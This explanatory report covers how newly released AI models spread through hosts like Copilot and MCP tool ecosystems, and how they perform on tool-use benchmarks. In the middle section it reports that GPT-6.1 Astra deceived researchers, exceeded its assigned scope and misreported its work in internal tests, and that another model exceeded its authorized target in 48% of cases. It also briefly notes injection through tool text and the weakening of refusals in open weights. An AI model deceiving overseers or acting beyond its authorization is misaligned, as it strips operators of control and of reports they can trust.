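Administrators can still block models one by one. GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* also lists models that are never on by default, whatever the company's general policy. These include unfinished models, open-weight models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is excluded because GitHub's agreement on data retention doesn't cover it. Companies that restrict where their data may be stored don't automatically get models that break those rules. Other hosts are more cautious than GitHub. TextCortex, a smaller AI platform for businesses, requires administrators to enable Astra for their teams and leaves them in control of the default, according to its notice *GPT-6 Astra is now available*.

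Price also slows access to new models. Copilot charges for GPT-6 Astra and its successor by usage, at OpenAI's list prices, and offers them only on its more expensive plans. People who don't pay may wait even longer. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), says at least 90% of ChatGPT users don't pay. He argues that OpenAI wants advertising partly so it can afford to give them its most powerful and expensive models.

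Prices fall quickly, however. Mynavi News gives scores from Artificial Analysis, which tests models and combines the results in an index. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, about the same as the original GPT-6 Astra. An average task cost $1.01 with Sol and $6.24 with Astra. Eleven weeks after Astra's launch, customers could buy roughly the same general ability for about a sixth of the price. Someone who couldn't afford the new level of capability in September might therefore have been able to afford it in November.

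Launch dates don't show how much work moved to the new models, so relying on them alone makes it easy to overestimate how fast users switch. GitHub's September and November notices, for instance, include no figures for how many Copilot users switched. The new model's share of all tool calls after a day, a week and a month would be more informative.

### When the developer holds a model back

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. Axios describes this level as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems. OpenAI released the model but restricted that ability. A few days before the launch, it announced that a group of testers would be the first to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and that wider access for defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

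OpenAI can enforce this restriction because Astra runs on computers that OpenAI or its partners control, and hosts must send every request there. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests and monitors its use for activity that may be unauthorized. It also describes a way to make the model refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Two hosts with the same tools can therefore get different behaviour from the same model on the same day.

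By November, the general delay had almost disappeared, but the cyber restrictions remained. Mint's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot* reports that both new models also meet the Critical threshold and come with additional restrictions and monitoring. Paying customers still got them on the first day, without the staged rollout used in September. OpenAI may have needed less time because it could build on safeguards from the first Astra. Competition may also have hurried the company, since the release came just days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg. Both may have contributed, and the launch dates don't show which mattered more.

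Anthropic gives the two kinds of access different names. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so what a user can do depends on which one they may use. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Artificial Analysis index in Mynavi News' comparison with 65 points, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 62.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it never released. The model was due in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI expected it to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. But in internal tests, it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of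 work it had done.

That weakness matters a great deal in a host with live connections. Companies using Copilot would probably have had GPT-6.1 Astra on by default within a day or so, with whatever tools and permissions their employees had already set up. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible tasks, its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, never went beyond its authorized target, while GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases. A newer model can therefore be more capable but less reliable about observing limits, so operators cannot assume it will stay within existing permissions as well as the last one did.

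Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra delayed users only briefly. If it had come out in October as planned, they would have had it about two to seven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also kept releasing smaller models, including GPT-6.1 Sol. Between the two Astra launches, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, and Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding tests. When a laboratory withholds a model, its customers may be able to switch to a competitor's.

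### How long restrictions last once weights are public

Google and Anthropic can still refuse requests to their rival models or withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model can't, because anyone can download its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine the model's output. Edwards and Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones.

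If that gap also applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model of similar general ability would appear in early January 2027. This is a rough guide, because the estimate is older than Astra and a typical gap in general ability doesn't show how soon open-weight models will match a particular skill, such as finding weaknesses in software. Their developers could also decide not to release a dangerous model. But four months is longer than the delays ordinary users faced from OpenAI's staged launch and cancelled model. It is a better estimate than those delays of how long restrictions on the most dangerous functions might keep comparable abilities out of general reach, and of how long defenders have to prepare.

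An open-weight model can use the same MCP servers as a closed one, since MCP messages don't identify the model. The user runs the model on their own or a rented computer and connects the host application to it. The model must be good at producing tool calls, but Willison's experience with small models on a laptop suggests that it no longer has to be one of the largest.

The developer cannot recall such a model. GitHub could remove GPT-5.2 from Copilot for everyone on a single date because it controlled the service. When thousands of people have a copy of the weights, the developer can publish a better version and ask them to delete the old one, but it cannot make them do so. It also cannot see what they ask the model to do, or suspend a user who misuses it. People with the technical skill can train the model further to weaken its refusals, so safeguards that work in a closed service may not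 last in a public copy.

Some delays remain even then. The largest open-weight models need many expensive chips, which is a bigger technical obstacle for a private user than for a company that can rent them. Operators of managed hosts can also refuse to offer these models. On GitHub, companies can't use DeepSeek or Kimi, two families of Chinese open-weight models, until an administrator enables them. This protects an organisation whose employees use only approved applications, but it doesn't affect someone who sets up their own host and has valid tokens for the services it connects to.

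## How many tools can a new model reach, and how many can it use at once?

By February 2026, developers had published at least 177,000 tools that models could call through MCP. Most agents are connected to only a tiny fraction of them, and a model that receives too many tool descriptions at once starts to pick the wrong tools. What a new model can use on its first day therefore depends on which tools its host has already connected and how many of them the model can choose among reliably.

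### Counting the public tools

The largest count comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), by Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, then added entries from Smithery, a public directory of MCP servers, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects without stars, then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check that each remaining entry was an MCP server rather than documentation or unrelated code. Servers also had to describe their tools clearly. The 19,388 servers that qualified had 177,436 tools, or about nine each.

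Claude then sorted the tools into three types by what they do. Perception tools read data, for example by searching the web. Reasoning tools analyse data, as a calculator does. Action tools do things such as edit files or send emails. Claude also matched each tool to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 18,796 occupational tasks. The catalogue is too long for a model to read at once, so Claude chose one of 12 broad fields, then a group of tasks within it, then a single task.

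To check these labels, Stein asked 14 people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning to classify 100 tools or servers each, without seeing Claude's answers. They agreed with Claude on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels, and on 78% of the broad fields of work. But most servers are for software work, so raters would often agree on the field by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.7 for the action labels but only 0.32 for fields of work. The figures on action tools are therefore more reliable than those on what the tools are for. Matches to single tasks were even less reliable, so Stein mainly reports results for the 12 broad fields and for the occupations that the tools support.

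| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Monthly server downloads | About 80,000 (January 2025) | About 14 million |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools' share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

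The number of public tools grew about 36-fold in thirteen months. The exact factor is uncertain because Stein dated each tool by when its server was created but took the tool lists from later snapshots. A tool added in August 2025 to a server created in January counts as a January tool, which makes the early total too high. Servers deleted before the snapshots are missing from the count, which makes it too low.

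### The shift towards action

Only 36% of the published tools are action tools, and about half are perception tools. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%, which mostly reflects which servers people chose to install. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. Among servers published by registered companies, the share of action tools rose further, from 21% to 71%.

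One of these servers is Microsoft's Playwright, which lets an agent open web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. A browser tool like this adds very little to a count of tools, but it can reach almost any website that a person can use. The total of 177,436 is therefore a poor measure of how much of the world agents can affect. An agent might use a browser tool to order groceries, download malware or file a tax return, so the tool's uses and risks are less obvious than those of a tool that transfers one cryptocurrency.

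The 65% also depends on how Stein counts tool use. Stein has download counts but no record of which tools agents called, so each download of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 survey of MCP servers, lists 29 tools for Playwright. One download of Playwright therefore adds 29 uses to Stein's total, even if the agent opens only one page, while one download of a server with a single search tool adds one. If Playwright's developers had combined its functions into five tools, the share of action tools would have been lower with no change in what agents did. The precise share means little, but the direction of the trend is probably right, since people clearly installed many more browser and computer-control servers.

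Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures, which come from the main public registries for JavaScript and Python software. The figures leave out servers that run remotely, since nobody needs to download them, and the ready-made connectors in chatbots such as Claude. They would therefore miss someone like Marta, who connects her calendar by clicking a button in an office assistant. Because of these gaps, Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. About half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States, but the location data cover only the Python registry, whose users are mainly Western, and count a download by a rented machine in an American data centre as American.

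### What kinds of work the tools cover

Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of the tools and 5% of the downloads. The download figures somewhat overstate software's share, because programmers are the people most likely to install a server themselves. IT tools make up 80% of usage in Smithery's counts, which include remote servers.

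A capability jump can therefore spread through existing connections much faster in programming than in most other fields. A model that suddenly became much better at medicine would have few public tools for practising it. Stein found servers for managing medication, filing taxes and steering drones, but in the most consequential occupations the tools typically cover the less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Hospitals and banks may have more capable private tools, which a search of public code would miss.

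Finance is the main exception, with more action tools than Stein expected for such consequential work. Servers that can make payments increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, which worries financial regulators because these payments are hard to reverse and less closely supervised. Stein developed this part of the monitoring with the Bank of England. Payment servers seem to have multiplied about as fast as everything else, since they grew about 34-fold while the total number of public tools grew 36-fold. They made up roughly 8% of all servers at the end of the period. The count doesn't measure how much money agents have moved through them.

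AI systems now help write many of the servers. Stein looked for traces of this in each project's first month, such as the line some coding agents automatically add naming themselves as co-author. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Anthropic's Claude accounted for 69% of the servers that had them. The true share is probably higher, since people can use AI without leaving a trace. In a sample of 197 projects, Stein's method caught only 28% of those whose documentation Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged as substantially AI-written. Part of the increase may come from coding agents signing their work more often. Even so, building a connector now takes much less human effort than it did in 2024, and if agents come to write their own whenever they need one, the stock of public tools will matter less.

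### How many of the servers work

A published server may be broken, empty or abandoned. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected listings from six online directories in the summer of 2025. After merging duplicates, they had 16,950 servers, of which only 8,060 passed their checks. The rest were mostly placeholders, unchanged copies of other projects, or projects with no working code. In one directory, MCP Market, barely a quarter of the 14,280 entries were valid. The researchers checked 500 entries by hand and found that their automatic filter had correctly identified invalid servers in 93.5% of cases.

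About 41% of the valid servers had received an update in the previous 90 days. Guo and colleagues also classed 21.9% as inactive for more than a year. That is hard to believe, because MCP was less than ten months old when they collected the listings. Some entries may link to older projects or carry the wrong date.

Stein's filters remove many of the empty projects, but a server can have a star and a clear description and still not run. The Microsoft researchers started the servers and used them. They took servers from Smithery and a similar directory run by Docker, then excluded duplicates, empty servers and servers that failed to start, which left 1,470. A program then prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to plan a test that called each tool at least once.

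The servers returned 5,983 results without marking them as errors. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of these, or 59%, described an error. Many popular servers require a login that the researchers didn't have, and some of GPT-4.1's test calls may have been poor, so this is not a failure rate for normal use. But a server should mark a failure whatever caused it. A host that relies on the error marker will treat these calls as successful, and the model has to work out from the text that something went wrong. The text may not help much, as when an academic search tool replied, "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs." The booking tool in the MCP specification returns a much more useful error, which includes today's date.

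The servers that people install are probably better than the average listing. Companies such as PayPal, Stripe and GitHub publish official servers for their own products. These servers contain only about 5% of the tools in Stein's collection but account for 45 million of its 78 million downloads. The thousands of weak servers inflate the number of tools much more than they hinder agents in practice.

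### From published tools to connected ones

To give an agent a published tool, someone has to add the server to the host and usually supply a login. Marta's office assistant has a calendar tool and a mail tool. When the operator replaces its model, the new model gets only those two, not the other 177,000 published tools.

Guo and colleagues examined 341 applications that connect to MCP servers and found that 276, or 81%, connected to only one. Most servers in the Microsoft survey had four tools or fewer, so an application with a single connection may well have only a few tools. But this count gives a hobby project the same weight as a chatbot with millions of users, and the most popular hosts can connect to many servers. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published in November 2025, describes developers who routinely give their agents hundreds or thousands of tools from dozens of servers.

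When a tool is already public, users can connect a new model to it without waiting for someone to write a connector, although they may still need their employer's permission. For example, a programmer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add the browser tool Playwright with a single command. If a new model turns out to be good at testing websites, its users can give it a browser within a minute.

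An agent with a browser or a command line can reach any public website and any system it has a login for, so its logins and permissions matter far more than the number of connected tools.

### How descriptions fill the context window

Models process text in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. These are different from the access tokens that let a host into a service. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Tool descriptions share this window with the user's request, the conversation so far, the results of earlier calls and the model's own working notes.

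Suppose a host is connected to 1,000 tools, each with a description of 300 tokens. If it loads them all, the descriptions take up

1,000 × 300 = 300,000 tokens

before the model has read a word of the user's request. That is more than twice the 128,000-token context window of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In GPT-5, with a window of 400,000 tokens, it would leave 100,000 for the work itself. GPT-4.1 accepts a million tokens and would have plenty of room left, but the host would still pay for the descriptions. It normally sends them again with every request to the model, so a job with twenty requests would put six million tokens of descriptions through it. Laboratories can store repeated text and charge less for it, which reduces the cost but doesn't free any space.

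Three hundred tokens per tool description is a modest estimate. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of five common servers whose 58 tool descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 each. At that rate, 1,000 tools would need 950,000 tokens. Slack's 11 tools alone take about 21,000. In one case at Anthropic, tool descriptions reached 134,000 tokens before engineers reduced them.

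Models also become less accurate as the number of tools grows, even when all the descriptions fit. Microsoft cites a test in which a large set of tools lowered some models' performance by up to 85%. At the time of Microsoft's survey, OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools in a request and advised developers to aim for fewer than 20. GitHub's server alone had 91 tools, though developers could choose to load only some of them, and the largest server in the survey had 256.

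Those limits date from 2025, and Microsoft expected each generation of models to handle more tools. If that happens, a stronger model will be able to use more of the tools that are already connected. For example, a host with 200 connected tools might have had to hide most of them from its old model but could show them all to the new one.

### How tools get in each other's way

Microsoft uses the term tool-space interference for cases where tools that work well separately make an agent less effective when combined. The simplest cause is a shared name. The survey found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool, and 32 servers offered a tool called `search`. MCP had no formal way to distinguish tools with the same name at the time, so each host needed its own solution. Claude Code adds an identifier to each tool's name, while OpenAI's toolkit for building agents stops with an error.

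Similar names can be worse than identical ones, because no software detects the problem. The survey lists `web_search`, `websearch`, `search_web` and more than a dozen other variants. Confusing two of these hardly matters if both search the same web. But a model that confuses `notification-send-user` with `notification-send-channel`, an example from Anthropic, could send a private message to a whole group, and both the host and the server would treat the call as valid.

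Models can also choose the right tool but fill in its inputs wrongly. An input schema can specify that a due date is text, but it may not show whether the date should be written as "2026-11-06" or "6 November". Developers can add a few sample calls to the tool's description. In Anthropic's internal tests, this raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%, but the samples make the descriptions even longer.

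Tools can interfere with each other even when they are easy to tell apart. Microsoft describes what might happen if developers added GitHub's server to Magentic-One, its team of cooperating agents. The team could then reach GitHub through a browser, the command line or the new server, and would have to choose between them at every step. The three routes don't share their state. If one agent switches to a different version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old one, and another agent may edit the wrong files. Logging in to the server doesn't log the browser in either.

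Long tool results cause problems later in a job. Half of the 1,312 tools Microsoft called successfully returned 98 tokens or fewer on average. But 16 returned more than 128,000, and one averaged 557,766, which is more than GPT-5 can take in. Even a result that fits may crowd out the user's instructions or leave no room for further calls. In one study Microsoft cites, overlong responses reduced performance by up to 91%.

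A server cannot easily prevent this, because MCP messages don't identify the model. It has to offer the same tools and long results to a small model on a laptop as to the most capable model on the market. The host has to adapt the tools and results to the model, and developers have two main ways to do this.

### Searching for tools on demand

A host can keep most of the descriptions out of the model's input until the model needs them. Anthropic introduced this for Claude in November 2025, and it works as follows:

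1. The developer marks most tools as deferred. Their descriptions go to Anthropic's system but not into the model's input.
2. The model receives the user's request, the few tools it uses most often and a search tool, which takes up about 500 tokens.
3. When the model needs something else, it calls the search tool with a query such as "github".
4. The search software compares the query with the names and descriptions of the deferred tools and returns the closest matches, typically three to five.
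5. The full descriptions of those tools enter the model's input, and the model calls one of them in the usual way.

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, using the search tool reduced the tokens used before work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. The savings grow with the number of tools. For the host with 1,000 tools of 300 tokens each, the search tool and five matches would take up 500 + 5 × 300 = 2,000 tokens instead of 300,000.

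Search also raised accuracy on Anthropic's tests with large collections of MCP tools, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Claude Opus 4.5. These are the company's own results for a feature it sells, and it doesn't describe the tasks in detail. They suggest that irrelevant descriptions caused much of the older model's difficulty. Opus 4.5 did better with every description loaded than Opus 4 did with search, so hosts can gain from both a better model and a better way of presenting tools.

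A model that has to search for tools may never find the right one, whereas a model given every description can at least consider them all. Anthropic contrasts a tool called `search_customer_orders`, whose description mentions dates, order status and shipping, with one called `query_db_orders`, described only as "Execute order query". A search for "shipping" would find the first and probably miss the second. A model that missed the tool it needed might tell a customer that it has no access to shipping information, even though the host is connected to a tool that provides it. Anthropic recommends that developers list the main kinds of tools in the model's instructions to guide its searches.

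The search also adds a step, which causes a delay. Anthropic sees less benefit in it when there are fewer than ten tools, or when the agent uses the tools in every conversation. The search also doesn't resolve confusing names, because a query for "notification" would return both of the tools that are easy to mix up.

When an agent can search for tools, an idle connection barely affects its accuracy at other work, so a company can leave its travel-booking server connected. More servers are therefore likely to still be connected, with their permissions in place, when the next model arrives.

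### Calling tools from code

Tool search shortens the descriptions but not the results. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fetch the transcript of a sales meeting from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce. The transcript enters the model's input as the result of the first call, and the model then has to write it all out again for the second. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make mistakes as it copies. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, calls this problem more subtle than the length of the descriptions, which developers had already discussed widely.

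The alternative is for the model to write a short program that calls the tools itself. Suppose a manager asks which of the 20 people in a team spent more than their travel budget last quarter. If the model calls the tools one at a time, it requests the list of people, then each person's expenses, then the limits for each grade. It ends up with some 2,000 expense items in its input and has to add them up. With code, the model writes something like this:

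```python
over_budget = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    expenses = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in expenses)
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        over_budget.append(person["name"])
print(over_budget)
```

The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can access. Each time it calls a tool such as `get_expenses`, it pauses while the host runs the call in the normal way. The result goes back to the program, not the model. When the program finishes, the model receives only the printed output, in this case two or three names. The program adds up the expenses, so the model can't make an arithmetic mistake, though it can still write the wrong formula.

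On complex research tasks, Anthropic found that calling tools through code reduced average use from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, or 37%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark of general assistant tasks. The 98.7% reduction in Anthropic's earlier article, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, comes from a single example in which the agent also looks up tool descriptions only when it needs them. The 37% is therefore a better guide to what a developer might expect from code alone.

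Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University independently compared agents that called tools one by one with agents that wrote code (*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, 2026). They gave both kinds of agent the same tasks, using ten MCP servers and three OpenAI models. The code-writing agents used fewer tokens and usually finished sooner. They completed most tasks in one or two program runs, while the others often needed dozens of steps. Result quality was similar in most cases.

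On some tasks that involved three servers, the code-writing agents did worse, typically because the program left out a case that the model hadn't foreseen. An agent that works step by step can notice an unexpected result and change course. Step-by-step agents also sometimes did better at open-ended reading, such as summarising Wikipedia or Reddit pages, where the next step depends on what the last page said. The code-writing agents did best on calculations and unit conversions. Some of their runs were very slow, mainly because the agent spent a long time looking through the available servers and tools.

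This evidence is limited because the comparison included only four tasks with three servers, and the models, GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1, were already old when the study came out. A stronger model might write programs that handle more of the cases these programs missed.

Anthropic says that the host's operator must also provide a secure sandbox, limits on computing resources and monitoring for code written by a model, none of which direct tool calls require. Felendler and colleagues add that attackers get more openings, because text in a tool's description, result or error message can influence the code that the agent runs next. A program can also repeat a mistake many times, for example by issuing 200 wrong refunds, and a person who has to approve each call separately may stop reading the requests carefully.

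Some developers let an agent search for tools and then call them by writing code. Gospodarczyk (2026), in *I was wrong about MCPs*, describes Kody, a personal assistant whose MCP server shows the agent only two tools, `search` and `execute`. The agent uses `search` to find a function and `execute` to run a program that calls it. These two tools give access to email, storage, scheduled jobs and other MCP servers, so counting tools would understate what the agent can reach. Kody can also save a program that works, such as one that prepares a weekly email report, and run it again the next time the user asks. If a stronger model takes over, it inherits the saved programs along with the tools. Those programs will run unchanged until the user or the new model replaces them.

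## Do stronger models get more done with the same tools?

Newer models generally complete more tasks than their predecessors when both have the same tools. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. If the tools, the tasks and the harness (the software around the model, such as its prompts and memory) stay the same, a higher score comes from the model or from chance.

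Early results with MCP tools were poor. In August 2025, *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reported that even the best models struggled with tasks on 11 real servers. A month later, GPT-5 had the best score on *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) but completed only 52.56% of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then.

### The same thousand tasks

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 tasks that human experts wrote for 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies AI laboratories with training data and tests. For each task, the model receives 6 to 37 tools and needs about four of them. The request never names a tool, so the model has to work out which ones to use.

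In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, plus the date and locality of their own most engaging advertising campaign. GPT-5 and an older model, GLM 4.5, both had the tools to do this. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign in a data store of construction company records, and reported that it couldn't find the campaign. GPT-5 found the right database and noticed that three campaigns were tied.

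Scale AI splits the correct answer into separate facts, five in this case. Another language model grades the final answer, giving 1 point for each correct fact, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for one that is wrong or missing. The tested model passes if it averages at least 0.75. GLM 4.5 scored 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.4, and failed. A model can call the tools in any order, since only the final answer is graded.

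In late October 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmark site, included these results for three series of models:

| Series | Pass rate, from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.5: 69.8%; 4.6: 76.8%; 4.7: 79.1%; 4.8: 82.2%; 5: 85.8% |
| GPT | 5.1: 50.1%; 5.2: 67.6%; 5.4: 70.6%; 5.5: 75.3%; 5.6 Sol: 81.8% |
| GLM (open-weight) | 4.7: 58.1%; 5.1: 75.6%; 5.2: 77.8%; 5.3: 84.2% |

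Every listed model did better than the one before it. Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so some of the gains from one model to the next could be chance, but the overall rise is too large for that. The share of failed tasks fell from 30.2% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 14.2% with Opus 5. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the best score, 88.1%.

Part of the improvement comes from higher reasoning settings. Scale AI ran Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 at a "high" level of reasoning effort and their immediate successors at higher levels, so the first step in each series reflects more computation as well as a new model. But scores also rose when the setting stayed the same, from 76.8% for Opus 4.6 to 82.2% for Opus 4.8, and from 67.6% for GPT-5.2 to 75.3% for GPT-5.5.

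Developers might also have trained their models on the tasks, half of which are public. Most models score higher on the public half, which Bandi and colleagues treat as a reason for closer checks but not proof of memorisation. One such check is to compare gains on the two halves, using the published scores. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, the pass rate rose by 25.8 points on the public tasks and 24.6 on the private ones. From Opus 4.5 to 4.7, it rose by 7.4 points on the public tasks and 11.2 on the private ones. Memorised answers therefore can't explain most of the gain, at least up to those models.

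The order at the top is less certain. Opus 4.7 ranked second, third or fifth out of 20 models, depending on which of three judges Bandi and colleagues used.

### Tasks that change something

An agent could delete a file by mistake during an MCP Atlas task and still pass, because the judge receives only its final answer. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), or Toolathlon, is a better test of action because a separate script for each task checks the state of the software at the end. It has 108 tasks for 32 applications with 604 tools.

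For example, an agent has to find homework that students emailed, run each program, and record a grade of 10 if it works or 0 if it doesn't. Some students submitted more than once, and only the latest version counts. The agent also needs a file of student numbers and another with the requirements. To make this realistic, Li and colleagues set up working email and course-management software with dozens of students. Each task runs in its own container, an isolated copy of the software, so one agent's mistakes can't affect another task.

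When *Toolathlon* launched in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 38.6%. It used about 20 turns per task, where a turn is one round of model output, including any tool calls. By June 2026 the best score on LLM Stats' *Toolathlon* leaderboard was 59.9%, by Claude Opus 4.8. This comparison is less reliable than the one on MCP Atlas, because Li and colleagues ran the first test themselves, while LLM Stats lists results that developers reported. Some of the 21-point gain may come from a better harness. But the same two models are 23 points apart on MCP Atlas, so a gain of about this size is plausible.

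A single release can bring a large improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, a customer says Opus 5 fully completed a Zapier workflow that all previous models had failed, which involved finding customers who might leave, alerting the right employees and writing a summary. But in OpenAI's table, Opus 5 scores only 26.9% on AutomationBench as a whole, so that workflow was not typical.

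Whole jobs remain much harder for models than short tool-use tasks. Scale Labs also runs the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on paid remote work. Claude Fable 5.1 passes 87.2% of MCP Atlas tasks but scores 17.92% on this index, and the best model in October scored 21.25%. A stronger model can do more with the same tools, but the gain depends on how much of the job consists of short, clearly specified tasks like those in MCP Atlas.

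### Why small gains matter in long tasks

A small improvement in each step can make a large difference over a long task. Suppose that an agent has to complete n steps, that it gets each one right with probability p, and that a mistake in one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in another. If the task fails whenever any step fails, the chance of success is

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

| Steps in the task | Success at 95% per step | Success at 99% per step |
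|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

The better model succeeds about 1.2 times as often on a five-step task and almost eight times as often on a 50-step task. A company that tries both models on short tasks might see only a modest improvement, then find that the new one can handle long tasks that were hardly worth attempting before.

The same arithmetic applies to whole tasks. Opus 4.5 passes 69.8% of MCP Atlas tasks and Muse Spark 1.1 passes 88.1%, a gain of 18 points. If a job consisted of five such tasks in a row and all of them had to succeed, the chance of finishing it would rise from 17% (0.698⁵) to 53% (0.881⁵), a gain of 36 points.

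By the same formula, a moderate improvement in the model can produce a large jump in its benchmark score. If workflows had 20 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from about 92% to 96% would raise the score from 18.1% to 41.4%, the same rise as on AutomationBench.

A new model can also get more done by taking fewer steps. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. If every turn had the same 1% chance of ruining the task, an agent would succeed 64% of the time with 45 turns and 79% of the time with 24.

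Fewer turns can also save time. In OpenAI's simulations of computer-use tasks, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. But better models aren't always faster. On MCP Atlas, Opus 4.7 was more accurate than Opus 4.5 but took 71 seconds per task instead of about 50.

### Where the formula fails

Agents can notice and repair their own mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in a share 1 − p of its steps and repairs a share r of those mistakes, its effective success rate per step is

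1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

An agent with a per-step success rate of p = 95% that repairs four out of five mistakes has an effective rate of 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 99%. It finishes 61% of 50-step tasks, compared with 8% for an agent that makes mistakes at the same rate but doesn't repair them. Better error recovery can therefore help as much as better accuracy.

Repair works best when the agent is reading data. It can repeat a search if it looked up the wrong customer, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong customer. To repair a mistake, the agent also has to notice it, which is difficult when a server returns an error without marking it as one, as many did in Microsoft's 2025 survey. The simple formula therefore fits tasks with many irreversible actions better than it fits research.

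Steps also differ in difficulty. An agent may handle 49 of them almost perfectly and fail at the one that requires an unusual date format, and an average success rate per step would hide this. MCPMark shows the same pattern between tasks. Wu and colleagues ran each task four times, and von Csefalvay (2025), in *A slow walk out of Dikika Cave*, discusses the results:

| GPT-5 on MCPMark | Measured | Expected if attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard |
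|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in a single attempt | 52.56% | 52.56% |
| Succeeds at least once in four attempts | 68.5% | 95% |
| Succeeds in all four attempts | 33.86% | 7.6% |

GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. Models are inconsistent, as Von Csefalvay concludes from the gap between 68.5% and 33.86%, but much less so than chance would predict. This helps a company that knows which tasks are in the first group, because it can give those to the agent and keep the others. When a better model arrives, the company has to find out which tasks have changed groups, and it can't learn that from the average score.

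Von Csefalvay suggested that general-purpose models might have reached their limits in tool use, so developers would need specialised ones. General-purpose models achieved the later scores on MCP Atlas and Toolathlon, which counts against this suggestion.

### Practice with the same tools

Tool use is partly a separate skill from general reasoning. OpenAI's o3 Pro was a leading model on math and coding benchmarks, but it passed only 44.5% of MCP Atlas tasks. In 40% of the tasks it failed, it made no tool calls. A model that gets much better at math may therefore not improve as much at using a calendar or a database.

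A shared standard makes it easier for laboratories to train models in this skill. To learn by trial and error, a model needs tasks, software that developers can reset after each attempt, and an automatic check of the result. With MCP, a laboratory can connect a model in training to the same servers that customers use, without writing its own connectors. Li and colleagues built Toolathlon for testing, but it has all three things that training would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted all 108 of its tasks in about 70 minutes, with ten running in parallel.

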